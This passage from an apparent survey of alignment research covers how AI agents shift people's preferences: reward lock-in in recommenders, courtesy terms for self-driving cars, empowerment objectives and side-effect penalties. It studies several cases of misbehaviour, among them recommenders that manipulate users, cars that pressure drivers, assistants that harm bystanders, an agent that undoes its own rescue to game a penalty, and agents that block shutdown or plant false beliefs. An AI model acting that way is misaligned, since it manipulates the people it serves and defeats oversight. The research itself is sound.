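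If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the designer measures his preferences, the agent instead receives a reward of 100 for every exposure and −100 for every step without one. If Bob loses interest, the agent shows him more of the content and turns him back, though by then he would score this at −100. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*, where the agent keeps someone in a cognitive state that they would otherwise have left. They describe a similar risk with a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when the designer learns his preferences. The chatbot may go on encouraging those patterns even if Charlie would eventually have questioned them. Asking him again later may not help, because he will give the same answer if the chatbot has kept him as he was.

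Maximising initial reward can also have the opposite effect and change the person, as in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, his preferences will change, and he will dislike the life and score it at −10 per step. An agent that maximises his initial reward still encourages him to start writing and keeps him at it, because that reward reflects his original wish to be a poet.

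In this case, the preference shift comes with the life Derek asked for and does not itself earn the agent its reward. The natural shifts reward has the same result, because without the agent Derek would still have wanted to be a poet. Carroll and colleagues point out that the agent would act the same way if any other number replaced the −10, so there is no limit on how unhappy the new self can be. They call the outcome undesirable but accept that readers may disagree. One reason to disagree could be that Derek knew poetry might not make him happy.

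### Requiring every self to agree

Philosophers have faced a similar problem with nudges, in which an institution steers people's choices by how it presents the options. As Carroll and colleagues recount, L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. Richard Pettigrew objected in 2022 that a manipulative nudge could pass this test by changing the people who judge it. Pettigrew's stricter condition is that people should consider the nudge beneficial both before and after it happens.

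*Unambiguous desirability* extends that condition from a single nudge to a whole policy. Write $EU_\theta(\pi)$ for the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ when self $\theta$ scores every step. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for all }\theta\in\Theta.$$

Every self the person could become must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction. Inaction always passes this test, so Carroll and colleagues also require Pareto efficiency, which means that no other passing policy may be better for one self without being worse for another. The agent must then do something useful whenever some policy is better than inaction for at least one self and worse for none. The test compares each self's score for the policy only with that self's score for inaction, so it does not assume that a point is worth the same to every self.

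The test sometimes permits influence even when the selves disagree. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an agent could persuade Taylor to do either. Each future self would prefer to have been steered towards its own career. But all of Taylor's selves agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome, so the agent may encourage either career.

No such agreement is possible in Bob's case. Each exposure replaces natural Bob's +10 with −100, a loss of 110 points, and nothing else the agent can do makes up for it. Any policy that might show him the content therefore fails the test, leaving only inaction. This is the right answer for Bob, but the test reaches it by giving every reachable self a veto, including selves that would exist only under policies nobody intends to use. A more persuasive agent can bring about more of these selves, so the test tends to become stricter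 as the agent becomes more capable.

The example of Diana shows that unambiguous desirability can forbid influence that a person would want. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. Tired Diana scores being left alone at +10 and a nudge at −100. A nudge energises her, and energised Diana scores being left alone at −100 and a nudge at +100. She would even want the trainer to nudge her when she is tired and doesn't want it to. Her scores are the same as Bob's, so unambiguous desirability forbids the nudge.

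Many people would nudge Diana but refuse to show Bob the content, though some would say that Diana is entitled to spend her evening on the couch. Either way, a general rule based only on the rewards and how they change must treat the two cases alike. To treat them differently, the designer needs other information, such as how the agent caused the change.

### Influence that people want

Banning all influence would also be a mistake. Carroll and colleagues note that influence may be the main benefit of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. A tutor has failed if the student ends the year with the same beliefs and interests they would have had without lessons. They conclude that designers must strike a balance between safely doing little and risking a misjudgment about which influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people generally help one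 another in acceptable ways without a theory that resolves these conflicts.

A direct reply came from Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*. They argue that influence on preferences is neither bad in itself nor avoidable, and that requiring every self to agree reduces the problem to triviality. That is too strong as a general claim, since the test lets an agent help Taylor, but it is a fair description of what happens to Diana. They would have a system maximise its estimate of the person's well-being, subject to five limits on how it may change the person:

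- It must not create too much conflict between the person's short-term wants, practical goals, sense of identity and values.
- Looking back at the end, the person must not be too dissatisfied with how things went. Kanwal and Tran call this reflective endorsement.
- It must not shift the person's preferences too far or too fast.
- It must not increase errors in the factual beliefs that shape those preferences.
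- When it is unsure what the person wants, it should give more weight to keeping their options open.

The third limit has a simple form. Let $\bar\theta_t(\pi)$ be the person's expected preferences at step $t$ under policy $\pi$, and let $d$ measure the distance between two sets of preferences. Then

$$\sum_t d\big(\bar\theta_t(\pi),\bar\theta_t(\pi_0)\big)\leq B,\qquad d\big(\bar\theta_t(\pi),\bar\theta_t(\pi_0)\big)\leq\delta_{\max}\ \text{ for every }t,$$

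where $B$ caps the total shift and $\delta_{\max}$ caps the gap at any one step. The baseline policy $\pi_0$ doesn't have to be inaction. For educational software, it could be a human tutor. If a pupil came to enjoy mathematics about as quickly as they would have with a good teacher, the software would use up little of its allowance.

Reflective endorsement, used alone, has the same weakness as final reward, because the system may have shaped the person doing the endorsing. Influenced Bob would endorse what happened to him. The limit on factual errors is more promising here. Conspiracy content would usually give Bob false beliefs, whereas a trainer can get Diana off the couch without telling her anything untrue. A designer who considers beliefs as well as rewards can therefore distinguish the two cases. Kanwal and Tran do not extend this limit to moral disagreement, so it would not catch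 a system that changed someone's values without misinforming them.

Kanwal and Tran offer a sketch and leave others to choose the measurements, limits and baseline. They acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when a person's preferences are already harmful. For example, doing nothing may leave someone addicted, and a cap on change from that baseline would count recovery as influence to be limited.

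### Using the cause of the change

Other researchers have tried to separate acceptable from unacceptable change by how it came about. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation in *Recognising the importance of preference change*. They also stress that people have preferences about how their own preferences change. Alice's first request could express such a preference, since she may have expected to weaken and not wanted the assistant to go along with it. A DR-MDP can represent these preferences only indirectly, and Carroll and colleagues suggest letting a reward function score the change from one self to another.

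If Alice changed her mind because she learned that a food was harmless, her later self is better informed, so the assistant has a reason to defer to it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that this reasoning does not extend to genuine changes in values, which leave a person neither better informed nor more rational than before. The designer still has to decide which of those changes are legitimate.

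*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers the same difficulty in the moral judgements people give an AI system as feedback. If a person's judgements shift for good reasons, the system should account for the change, for instance by reweighting their answers. If they vary at random, training methods that tolerate noise are more suitable. To choose between these approaches, the designer has to know why the judgements changed, and a record of the person's answers may not show this.

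Another approach is to help people think before the system learns what they want. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a language model to guide each user through a reflective dialogue about how an AI agent should behave, and builds the reward from that dialogue. This should capture more considered preferences than a record of clicks would. The reward still comes from one period of the person's life, so it could lock in those views unless the designer repeats the dialogue. The dialogue may also shape the preferences it is meant to discover. Kanwal and Tran cite the classic finding that people favour a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate.

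Some people object to deliberate influence whatever its effects. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users. Many of them wanted to make their own decisions, and others worried about bias from designers, companies, governments or religious bodies. These objections concern who is influencing people and why, and neither Bob's nor Diana's rewards record that information.

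People may also fail to notice the change that a designer wants them to judge. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed people through repeated conversations with language models, some of them personalised. Participants reported that their conversations grew more intimate, with no difference between groups. Yet the logs suggested that people may have disclosed personal information more often to the personalised models, most consistently to those with a memory. The study recommends letting users easily find and delete what they have shared if they cannot endorse it on reflection. Users cannot delete a change of opinion in the same way, so designers have to limit that kind of influence before the agent acts.

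## Adding the person's interests to the agent's reward

When an agent scores well by making someone else worse off, the most direct correction is to subtract that person's loss from the agent's reward. Sun and colleagues developed a version of this for cars in 2018. Later researchers have measured the loss in other ways or tried to make the agent help people whose wishes it does not know.

### The courtesy term

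Sun and colleagues use costs, which the car minimises, instead of rewards. They keep the nested planning of Sadigh and colleagues, in which a human model predicts the driver's best response to each plan. The same model also gives the driver's cost after that response. The car chooses the plan $\mathbf{u}_A$ that minimises

$$C_A(\mathbf{u}_A,\mathbf{u}_H)=C_{\text{self}}(\mathbf{u}_A,\mathbf{u}_H)+\lambda\,\max\{0,\;C_H(\mathbf{u}_A,\mathbf{u}_H)-C_H^{\text{base}}\}.$$

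$C_{\text{self}}$ is the car's own cost, which covers safety, comfort, speed and distance from its goal. $C_H$ is the driver's cost under the plan, and $C_H^{\text{base}}$ is what that cost would have been in a baseline situation. The part with the maximum is the *courtesy term*, and $\lambda$ is its penalty weight.

The maximum penalises the car for leaving the driver worse off than the baseline but doesn't reward it for leaving them better off. The researchers justify this with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes against a reference point and weigh losses more heavily than gains. If the baseline is the driver's reference point, the car should give more weight to avoiding inconvenience than to doing favours. But this supports giving favours less weight, not ignoring them altogether as the formula does.

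The researchers could have penalized the car for the driver's whole cost, with no baseline. They decided against it because the car would then be penalized for costs it had not caused, which might make it too cautious. This objection is weaker than it looks, because a cost that the car can't affect is the same under every plan and so doesn't change which plan the car picks.

In an invented example of what the cut-off at zero does, merging lowers the car's reward by 2 and the driver's by 5, while waiting lowers the car's by 4 and the driver's by 1.

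| Plan | Car's own cost | Driver's cost | Total with a baseline of 1 | Total with a baseline of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | 2 | 5 | 2 + 4λ | 2 |
| Wait | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

With a baseline of 1, the car waits once λ exceeds 0.5. With a baseline of 5, the car merges whatever the value of λ, because merging leaves the driver no worse off than the baseline and the car gets no reward for saving the driver 4 by waiting. The baseline affects the choice only because the term is cut off at zero. If the term could go below zero, the totals for a baseline of 5 would be 2 and 4 − 4λ, and the car would again wait once λ exceeded 0.5.

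### Three baselines

Sun and colleagues compare three baselines. In each, the driver does whatever is best for them in the imagined situation.

| Baseline | Imagined situation | Formula for $C_H^{\text{base}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Car absent | The car is not on the road | $\min_{\mathbf{u}_H} C_H(\mathbf{u}_H)$ |
| Car fully helpful | The car does whatever suits the driver best | $\min_{\mathbf{u}_A,\mathbf{u}_H} C_H(\mathbf{u}_A,\mathbf{u}_H)$ |
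| Car continuing | The car goes on as it was, for example at the same speed | $\min_{\mathbf{u}_H} C_H(\mathbf{u}_A^{\text{prev}},\mathbf{u}_H)$ |

Often the choice of baseline makes no difference. For example, if the car plans to move into a driver's lane, the driver would keep going undisturbed under all three baselines. The baselines give different results in a simulation where the driver wants to turn right and the car is approaching from the left.

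If the baseline is a car that is absent or fully helpful, the driver turns at once. Making them wait then increases the courtesy term, so a courteous car slows down to let them go. If the baseline is a car that simply continues, the driver has to slow down anyway. Going first adds nothing to the driver's baseline cost, so the courtesy term is zero. Braking would only raise the car's own cost, so the car goes first however large the weight on courtesy.

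The third baseline is meant as a fairer standard than full helpfulness, because the car may have a passenger whose needs also count. The baseline's weakness is that it depends on the car's own recent behaviour. If the car has just sped up towards the junction, it only has to treat the driver as well as a car that keeps coming would.

The fully helpful baseline is by definition the lowest cost the driver could have, so no plan can go below it and the cut-off never applies. The car therefore plans exactly as if the designer had added λ times the driver's whole cost, which is the option the researchers rejected. The same is true when the baseline is the car's absence, in any situation where the car can only get in the driver's way. A designer who wants to stop a car from pressuring people should probably use one of these two baselines and control the car's caution through the weight λ.

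### Courteous cars and real drivers

Sun and colleagues simulated a road at a tenth of real size, with a speed limit of one metre per second and a car that planned one second ahead. When both cars started at 0.85 metres per second, a selfish car merged just in front of the driver, who had to brake. As the weight on the driver's interests increased, the car left a larger gap, until the driver could keep a steady speed. When both cars started at 0.9 metres per second, the courteous car slowed down and merged behind the driver. In the left-turn simulation, the selfish car forced an oncoming driver to brake, while the courteous car waited in the middle of the intersection until the driver had passed.

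They also tested whether people drive as if they had a courtesy term. They took 153 changes into the left lane on Interstate 80 in California from NGSIM, a dataset of vehicle movements recorded by cameras. Using 100 of these, they learned one cost function with the courtesy term and one without, then planned the other 53 lane changes with each. The paths planned with the courtesy term were significantly closer to those people had taken, and left more room for the driver behind, than the paths planned without it.

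The held-out lane changes matter most in this result, because adding a term nearly always improves the fit to the training data. They support the claim that people leave more room than the selfish model predicts, but they are weaker evidence of why, since a large gap also protects the driver who leaves it.

### Comparing what the driver does with and without the car

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data*, measure courtesy by how much the car changes the other driver's behaviour. Let $P_0(\mathbf{u}_H)$ be the probability that the driver would choose the actions $\mathbf{u}_H$ if the car were absent, and $P(\mathbf{u}_H\mid\mathbf{u}_A)$ the probability given the car's plan. Both come from a noisily optimal human model. The reward for courtesy is

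$$r_{\text{court}}(\mathbf{u}_A)=\exp\left(-\sum_{\mathbf{u}_H}P_0(\mathbf{u}_H)\,\log\frac{P_0(\mathbf{u}_H)}{P(\mathbf{u}_H\mid\mathbf{u}_A)}\right).$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical, which gives the car the maximum reward of 1.

Suppose a driver alone on the road would hold speed with probability 0.9 and brake with probability 0.1. If the car waits and these probabilities stay the same, the reward is 1. If the car merges and the probabilities become 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence is 0.9 log(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.8) ≈ 1.15, and the reward falls to about 0.32.

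Wang and colleagues tried this in a simulated roundabout, with starting positions taken from recorded traffic. One car was joining the roundabout while another was already in it. In separate runs, the joining car was rewarded only for serving its own interests, only for courtesy, or only for confidence, meaning how sure it was of what the other driver would do.

| Joining car's only aim | Average distance between the cars | Average time until one car was through |
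|---|---|---|
| Its own interests | 8.74 m | 4.63 s |
| Courtesy | 10.26 m | 4.38 s |
| Confidence | 5.74 m | 5.24 s |

The courteous car left more room and finished sooner. When it was ahead, it sped up to get out of the way, and otherwise braked to let the other car through. These runs are a favourable test, because the other car was a simulated follower that knew the joining car's plan exactly. They also don't show what happens when a designer combines courtesy with the car's own interests.

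A reward term that sounds cautious can still have bad effects. When the car was rewarded for being confident about what the other driver would do, it slowed down in front of the other car or chased it from behind, which left the driver with fewer sensible responses.

A behavioural measure doesn't require the designer to decide how heavily to penalise each kind of harm, but it treats welcome and unwelcome changes alike. If the car holds back a lorry so that a driver can turn sooner, the car loses reward for changing what the driver does. The measure can also miss harm that leaves behaviour unchanged. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) gives the example of an automated car that overtakes a slower vehicle through its blind spot and then cuts in. This may be objectively safe, but the people in the slower vehicle may feel at considerable risk. If their driver carries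 on as before, the KL measure is zero.

### Choosing the penalty weight

In the merging example, the car waits once λ exceeds 0.5, because merging gains the car 2 and loses the driver 4. The weight converts the driver's losses into the units of the car's reward, so the threshold depends on the scale used to record those losses. If the designer had recorded the same inconvenience on a scale twice as large, the threshold would be 0.25. The driving data don't determine how much one person's loss should count against another's, just as nothing settled how to add up the scores of Bob's different selves. With any fixed weight, the car will also still impose on people if it gains enough by doing so. At a weight of 1, it would still merge if merging gained it 10 and the driver lost 4.

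A designer can learn the weight from people's driving. Sun and colleagues did this with the NGSIM lane changes and got a weight of 98,900, compared with 1 for distance from the target lane. The number means little outside their model, because each term has its own units. Sun and colleagues doubt that designers should rely on this method, because it reproduces how people drive, which may not be how a car should drive. They suggest that designers might want a car to be more courteous than people are, particularly when nobody is inside.

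A learned weight also depends on whose driving it comes from. Wang and colleagues estimated which of their three terms dominated real drivers' behaviour from moment to moment. Courtesy accounted for 49% among drivers entering an American roundabout with stop signs, 31.0% at another American roundabout where entering drivers only had to yield, and 14.4% at a German roundabout with the same yield rule. The last two figures come from only 25 and 26 pairs of cars, too few to show much about how American and German drivers differ, but the results do suggest that a weight learned at one junction may be wrong at another.

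The alternative is to set the weight by hand and watch what happens, but the results do not always improve steadily. Ren, Elliott and colleagues (2019), in *How Shall I Drive?*, charge a car for the squared difference between its planned motion and the motion it thinks the other driver would like it to make. They varied the weight on this term in a simulated intersection with a cautious driver:

| Weight | Departure from what the driver wanted | Steps until the two agreed on who should go | Who went first |
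|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 39.4 | 43 | Car |
| 0.10 | 31.2 | 44 | Car |
| 0.15 | 14.8 | 45 | Driver |
| 0.30 | 11.2 | 49 | Driver |
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 57 | Driver |
| 0.70 | 2.2 | 20 | Driver |

Each increase in the weight on the driver's interests brought the car's behavior closer to what the driver wanted. But up to a weight of 0.50, the car and driver also took longer to understand each other, because a partly courteous car is hard to interpret. At 0.70, the car gave way clearly, and the two resolved the interaction in 20 steps.

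Low weights have a less obvious problem, because they can make the car's pressure on the driver milder without removing it, and an observer might easily mistake this for courtesy. Without the penalty, the car drove so as to make the driver believe it was aggressive, and the driver yielded. At a weight of 0.10, the car arrived at the intersection slightly ahead and, as Ren and colleagues put it, gently forced the driver to yield.

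Sun and colleagues let the car's designers decide how much weight to give courtesy. The designers' customers are the passengers, who lose time when the car is courteous, while the other drivers, who benefit, have no say. A manufacturer therefore has a commercial reason to set the weight low, and a regulator may need to set a minimum.

### When the agent does not know what the person wants

The courtesy term needs a cost function for the person. Specifying one is plausible for a driver, but a general assistant may have little information about its user's goals. One proposal is to reward the assistant for increasing the person's *empowerment*, their capacity to bring about different outcomes.

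Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined empowerment in 2005 as the *channel capacity* between a person's actions and the state that follows:

$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\max_{p(a\mid s)} I(a\,;\,s'\mid s).$$

Here $s$ is the present state, $a$ is a sequence of actions, and $s'$ is the state after those actions. $I$ is the mutual information, the number of bits that knowing the actions reveals about the resulting state. The maximum is over all the ways the person might choose the actions.

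Someone in a room with four unlocked doors to four different places has an empowerment of two bits, because log₂ 4 = 2. If an assistant blocks two of the doors, it falls to one bit. If the person ends up in a random place whichever door they choose, their empowerment is zero, because their choice has no influence on the outcome. The formula doesn't include what the person wants, so the assistant gains nothing by winning their approval.

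*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that suggest code. Each next word of routine code is easy to predict, so writing it gives the programmer little influence over the finished program. The assistant should write that part and stop when the programmer has a real decision to make. To find the stopping points, the researchers used a language model to estimate how probable each piece of a program was, given the code before it. They then trained the assistant to produce the longest continuation whose probability stayed above a threshold.

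In tests with a simulated programmer, assistants trained this way raised the success rate on difficult problems by an average of 192% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Eighteen people also tried the empowering assistant and an untrained model limited to short suggestions, without knowing which was which, and 78% said they would rather use the empowering assistant (p = 0.015). It made about 208 suggestions per person, of which people accepted 8.08%, while the untrained model made about 333, of which they accepted 6.18%. More people found the empowering assistant's suggestions relevant, but that difference was not statistically significant.

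This is encouraging evidence that an assistant can be more useful by leaving decisions to the person. It is less informative about whether rewarding empowerment keeps a planning agent from exploiting people, because Ellis and colleagues trained the assistant to copy existing programs up to a certain point and never had it search for actions that would raise somebody's empowerment. A planner that does search for such actions may find unintended ways to raise the empowerment score.

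### Helping one person at another's expense

Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, trained assistants that used search. Each assistant worked in a small grid with two simulated people: a *user*, whose empowerment it was supposed to increase, and a *bystander*. Each person received a reward for reaching a goal, and both could occupy the same goal square, so they weren't in competition.

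In one grid, boxes trap the user in a corner. The assistant pushes a box aside, which frees the user but blocks the corridor the bystander needs. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping out of the way. In another grid, the researchers let the assistant freeze the bystander for four steps at a time, and it learned to do so even though its reward included no term for the bystander.

The researchers then varied the goals in the corridor grid to produce 110 versions, and the assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 106 of them. They designed the grid by hand and point out that the effect requires a bottleneck, so this proportion shouldn't be taken as an estimate of how often the effect would occur in a home or hospital. But the result also held for three other measures of a person's options, so the problem does not come from one particular formula.

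The courtesy term has the same gap. In one of the simulations by Sun and colleagues, an obstacle forces the car to use an oncoming driver's lane, and a vehicle following the car might get in the oncoming driver's way. The courtesy term covers only the oncoming driver, so when its weight is high enough, the car backs up and blocks the vehicle behind until the oncoming driver has passed. The researchers treat this as collaboration, even though it holds up the vehicle behind, and admit that it may not be practical on real roads.

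An obvious remedy is to include everyone's interests in the agent's reward. For cars, *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* proposes a planner that can minimise risk from the perspective of any road user. Yang and colleagues tried rewarding their assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In the 106 versions where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and had no significant effect in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward than before. Some loss is reasonable if the user's earlier gains came from harming someone else, but the loss gives the person who bought the assistant a reason to prefer the old objective.

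### A fairer total

The sum of people's empowerment doesn't depend on how it is shared, so a large gain for one person can cancel another's loss. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes a total that favours people with little power. It builds on *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), which also combined power across people and over time.

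They begin with goals instead of actions. Let $C_h^{g}(s)$ be the probability that person $h$ will attain goal $g$ from state $s$, reduced for delay. The power of one person, and of everyone together, is

$$I_h(s)=\log_2\sum_{g}C_h^{g}(s)^{\zeta},\qquad P(s)=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}.$$

The first sum covers every goal the person might have, so the agent doesn't need to know which one they have. The exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1, which makes a choice between two certain outcomes worth more than a choice between two gambles. The suggested value is 2. The number $\xi$ sets how strongly the total favours the least powerful.

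Suppose $\xi$ is 1 and two people can each attain any of four goals with certainty. Each has two bits of power, and the total $P$ is 1. Now suppose instead that one person can attain any of sixteen goals, which gives them four bits, and the other can attain only one, which gives them zero bits. Their power still sums to four bits, but $P$ falls to about −0.09, so the agent prefers the equal arrangement.

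The researchers prove a stronger protection. If one person drops from one bit of power to none, no gain to $k$ other people who also started with one bit can make up for it, as long as $k\leq 2^{\xi}-1$. With $\xi=1$, this protects a person against the interests of one other person. Protecting them against the interests of a million others would require $\xi$ to be about 20, at which point the agent would ignore almost everyone except the least powerful. Someone still has to choose $\xi$, as they did the penalty weight.

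The full objective also covers future times and uncertain outcomes. The agent is more likely to pick actions with higher expected power, but it does not always pick the highest, because the measure will inevitably leave out some aspects of power. Heitzig and Potham work out what such an agent would do in simple cases. Because the measure depends on how well people can use their options, the agent would offer a large but manageable menu, whereas an agent maximising Klyubin's empowerment would offer as many options as possible. Heitzig and Potham's agent would also ask people to confirm their commands. In one example, where the person gives the wrong command 10% of the time, it asks once before acting.

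Some other predictions are less reassuring. The agent might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them to attain their goals, for instance by making each person expect the others to cooperate. The researchers suggest also penalising the agent when people's beliefs about how others will behave differ from what its own model predicts. In another example, the agent usually allows a person to pause it but disables a button that would destroy it, because the person would permanently lose its help. All of this is theory about small, idealised situations, and the researchers call for independent attempts to find cases where the proposal fails.

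### Relying on the model that the agent exploited

The courtesy term calculates the driver's loss using the same human model that the car uses to predict when the driver will brake. If the model is right about the driver's reactions and the reward only left out the driver's loss, this is what the designer needs. But if the model is wrong about the driver, the correction will be wrong too.

In the merging example, suppose the model estimates the driver's cost as 2 when it is really 5. With a baseline of 1 and a weight of 1, the car calculates a total cost of 3 for merging and 4 for waiting, so it merges. With the true cost, the total for merging would be 6 and the car would wait. Such errors occur. Some of the driver models described earlier had learned to give collisions a low weight, and a courteous car with such a model would treat a near-collision as a small inconvenience to the other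 driver.

An agent rewarded for empowering a person doesn't need to know what the person wants, but it still needs to predict what they will do. Yang and colleagues' assistant estimated the user's options by assuming that the user moved at random. Ellis and colleagues used a language model to predict what a programmer would write next. Heitzig and Potham need a model of how people would pursue every goal they might have, and they warn that training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model, which would allow "wishful thinking" by the agent about how much it was helping.

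Adding the person's interests is also difficult when the agent can change what the person wants. The courtesy term assumes that a driver's preferences are the same before and after the manoeuvre, which is reasonable over a few seconds. But a recommender can influence a user for months, and a term for the user's satisfaction at each moment would give it the same incentive that real-time reward does to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

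Empowerment doesn't have this fault, but it may not penalize Bob's conversion at all. He can still click on any article he likes afterward, so he has lost nothing by Klyubin's measure. Heitzig and Potham's measure would penalize the recommender for his new beliefs only if they made him worse at attaining goals in general. A designer who objects to the conversion itself needs a reward term that measures how far the agent has changed Bob.

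## Penalising the changes an agent causes in people

Research on *side effects*, the unnecessary changes an agent makes to its surroundings while doing its task, offers a general way to penalise an agent for changing someone. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares a robot that has to break eggs to make an omelette with one that takes the shortest path across a room and may break a vase it could easily have avoided. The designer wants to allow the broken eggs and prevent the broken vase, without listing every object that might break.

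Their solution subtracts a penalty from the reward at each step:

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $s_{t+1}$ is the state after the agent acts, $s'_{t+1}$ is a baseline state, $d$ measures how far apart the two states are, and $\beta$ is the penalty weight. Walking through the vase saves only a little time, so a moderate weight makes it a bad choice. The omelette earns enough reward to outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs. To protect people's opinions in the same way, a designer needs a suitable measure and baseline.

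### Measuring the deviation

One simple measure is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. But any irreversible change then receives the maximum penalty, so an agent that has broken one vase loses nothing more by breaking a hundred. *Relative reachability* avoids this by averaging over all possible states:

$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\{R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\}.$$

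$R(x;y)$ is how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $|S|$ is the number of states. If there are ten states, all fully reachable from the baseline, an action that puts one out of reach has a deviation of 0.1, and an action that puts six out of reach has a deviation of 0.6.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure lost or gained abilities instead. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent a set of extra reward functions and penalises actions that change how well it could do on them:

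$$R_{AUP}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

$Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward of type $i$ the agent could expect if it took action $a$ now, $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. Suppose the agent could earn 10 on each of two extra rewards if it does nothing, but 6 and 12 if it takes some action. The changes of 4 and 2 add up to 6, and dividing by 20, the total for doing nothing, gives 0.3.

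The extra rewards don't have to resemble what the designer wants. Turner and colleagues drew them at random, and in one small grid world five were enough to prevent the side effect, because many goals depend on the same things. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) applied the method to larger simulated worlds, where a single learned reward worked well, according to *Be Considerate* (2021).

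The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Otherwise an agent about to be switched off could prevent the shutdown without penalty, since staying on only increases what it can achieve. A large weight $\lambda$ can stop the agent from finishing its task. In these grid worlds, reaching the goal earned 1 and ended the episode, which reduced every $Q_i$ to zero and made the fraction equal to 1. The net reward for finishing was therefore $1-\lambda$, so the agent never finished when $\lambda$ was above 1.

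Neither measure does much to protect Bob's opinions from an agent that can turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob returns to his original state if the agent leaves him alone, so that state remains easy to reach and relative reachability barely changes. Attainable utility depends on what the agent can achieve, which Bob's opinions may not affect. The designer therefore has to measure his opinions in order to protect them.

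### Choosing what to compare with

Krakovna and colleagues found that a poor baseline can create bad incentives. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent may try to stop changes it did not cause. In their simulated sushi restaurant, the agent takes a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because an eaten dish can't be restored. A recommender with this baseline would have a reason to stop teenagers from outgrowing their tastes.

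Measuring changes against what would have happened if the agent had never acted removes that incentive but creates another. In a second simulation, the agent earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent is penalised at every later step while the vase is intact. It therefore collects its reward, then puts the vase back on the belt. Similarly, an app that earned a reward for helping someone quit smoking could avoid further penalties by getting them to start again.

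The *stepwise* baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step, given everything the agent has already done. It penalises each change once, so the agent gains nothing by undoing it. Some effects appear late, so the comparison has to project both situations into the future.

If the penalty counts a change only once, an agent can still gain by changing people permanently. Suppose changing a user permanently brings one extra click a day and carries a penalty equal to 20 clicks. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent incurs that penalty once and has a net gain after 20 days. Under the never-acted baseline, it would incur the penalty every day, so the extra clicks would never outweigh it.

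### Learning how preferences change

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, developed a penalty for preference shifts themselves. They represent a user's preferences at step $t$ as a list of numbers $u_t$ and an item as a similar list $x_t$. The engagement from an item is $x_t^\top u_t$, which is high when the two match. In their experiments both are directions on a circle, so engagement is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they are opposite.

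A platform's logs contain the lists of items it showed and what users clicked on, but not what users preferred. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to estimate a user's next preferences from their history. To predict clicks from these estimates, they assumed a formula for how people choose, in which users are more likely to click on items that better match their preferences. Training adjusts the network until the predicted clicks fit the logs.

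The network can then forecast the effects of a new recommender before anyone releases it. The recommender picks a list of items, the network simulates the user's choice, and both go into the history for the next step. Averaging many runs shows how users' preferences are likely to change.

To decide which changes to penalise, Carroll and colleagues specify *safe shifts*, meaning changes they are willing to trust. One option is no change from the initial preferences, $u_0$. The other is the *natural preference shift*, which they define as the change that would occur under random recommendations, giving preferences $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$. For a recommender $\pi$, the distance from a safe shift is

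$$D(u^\pi,u^{\text{safe}})=\sum_t\mathbb{E}\big[(x_t^\pi)^\top u_t^\pi-(x_t^\pi)^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\big].$$

The distance measures how much better the chosen items suit the user as they now are than they would suit the user after a safe shift. Suppose a user's preferences start at 130° on the circle and the recommender moves them to 270°, then shows an item at 270°. Engagement is 1, but under the original preferences it would be cos 140°, or −0.77, so this step adds 1.77 to the distance. If the recommender instead showed the changed user an item at 130°, the step would subtract 1.77. The formula therefore penalises the recommender for showing what only the changed user likes, and penalises the change itself only indirectly.

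If $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ are the weights on the two distances, subtracting them from engagement and collecting terms gives

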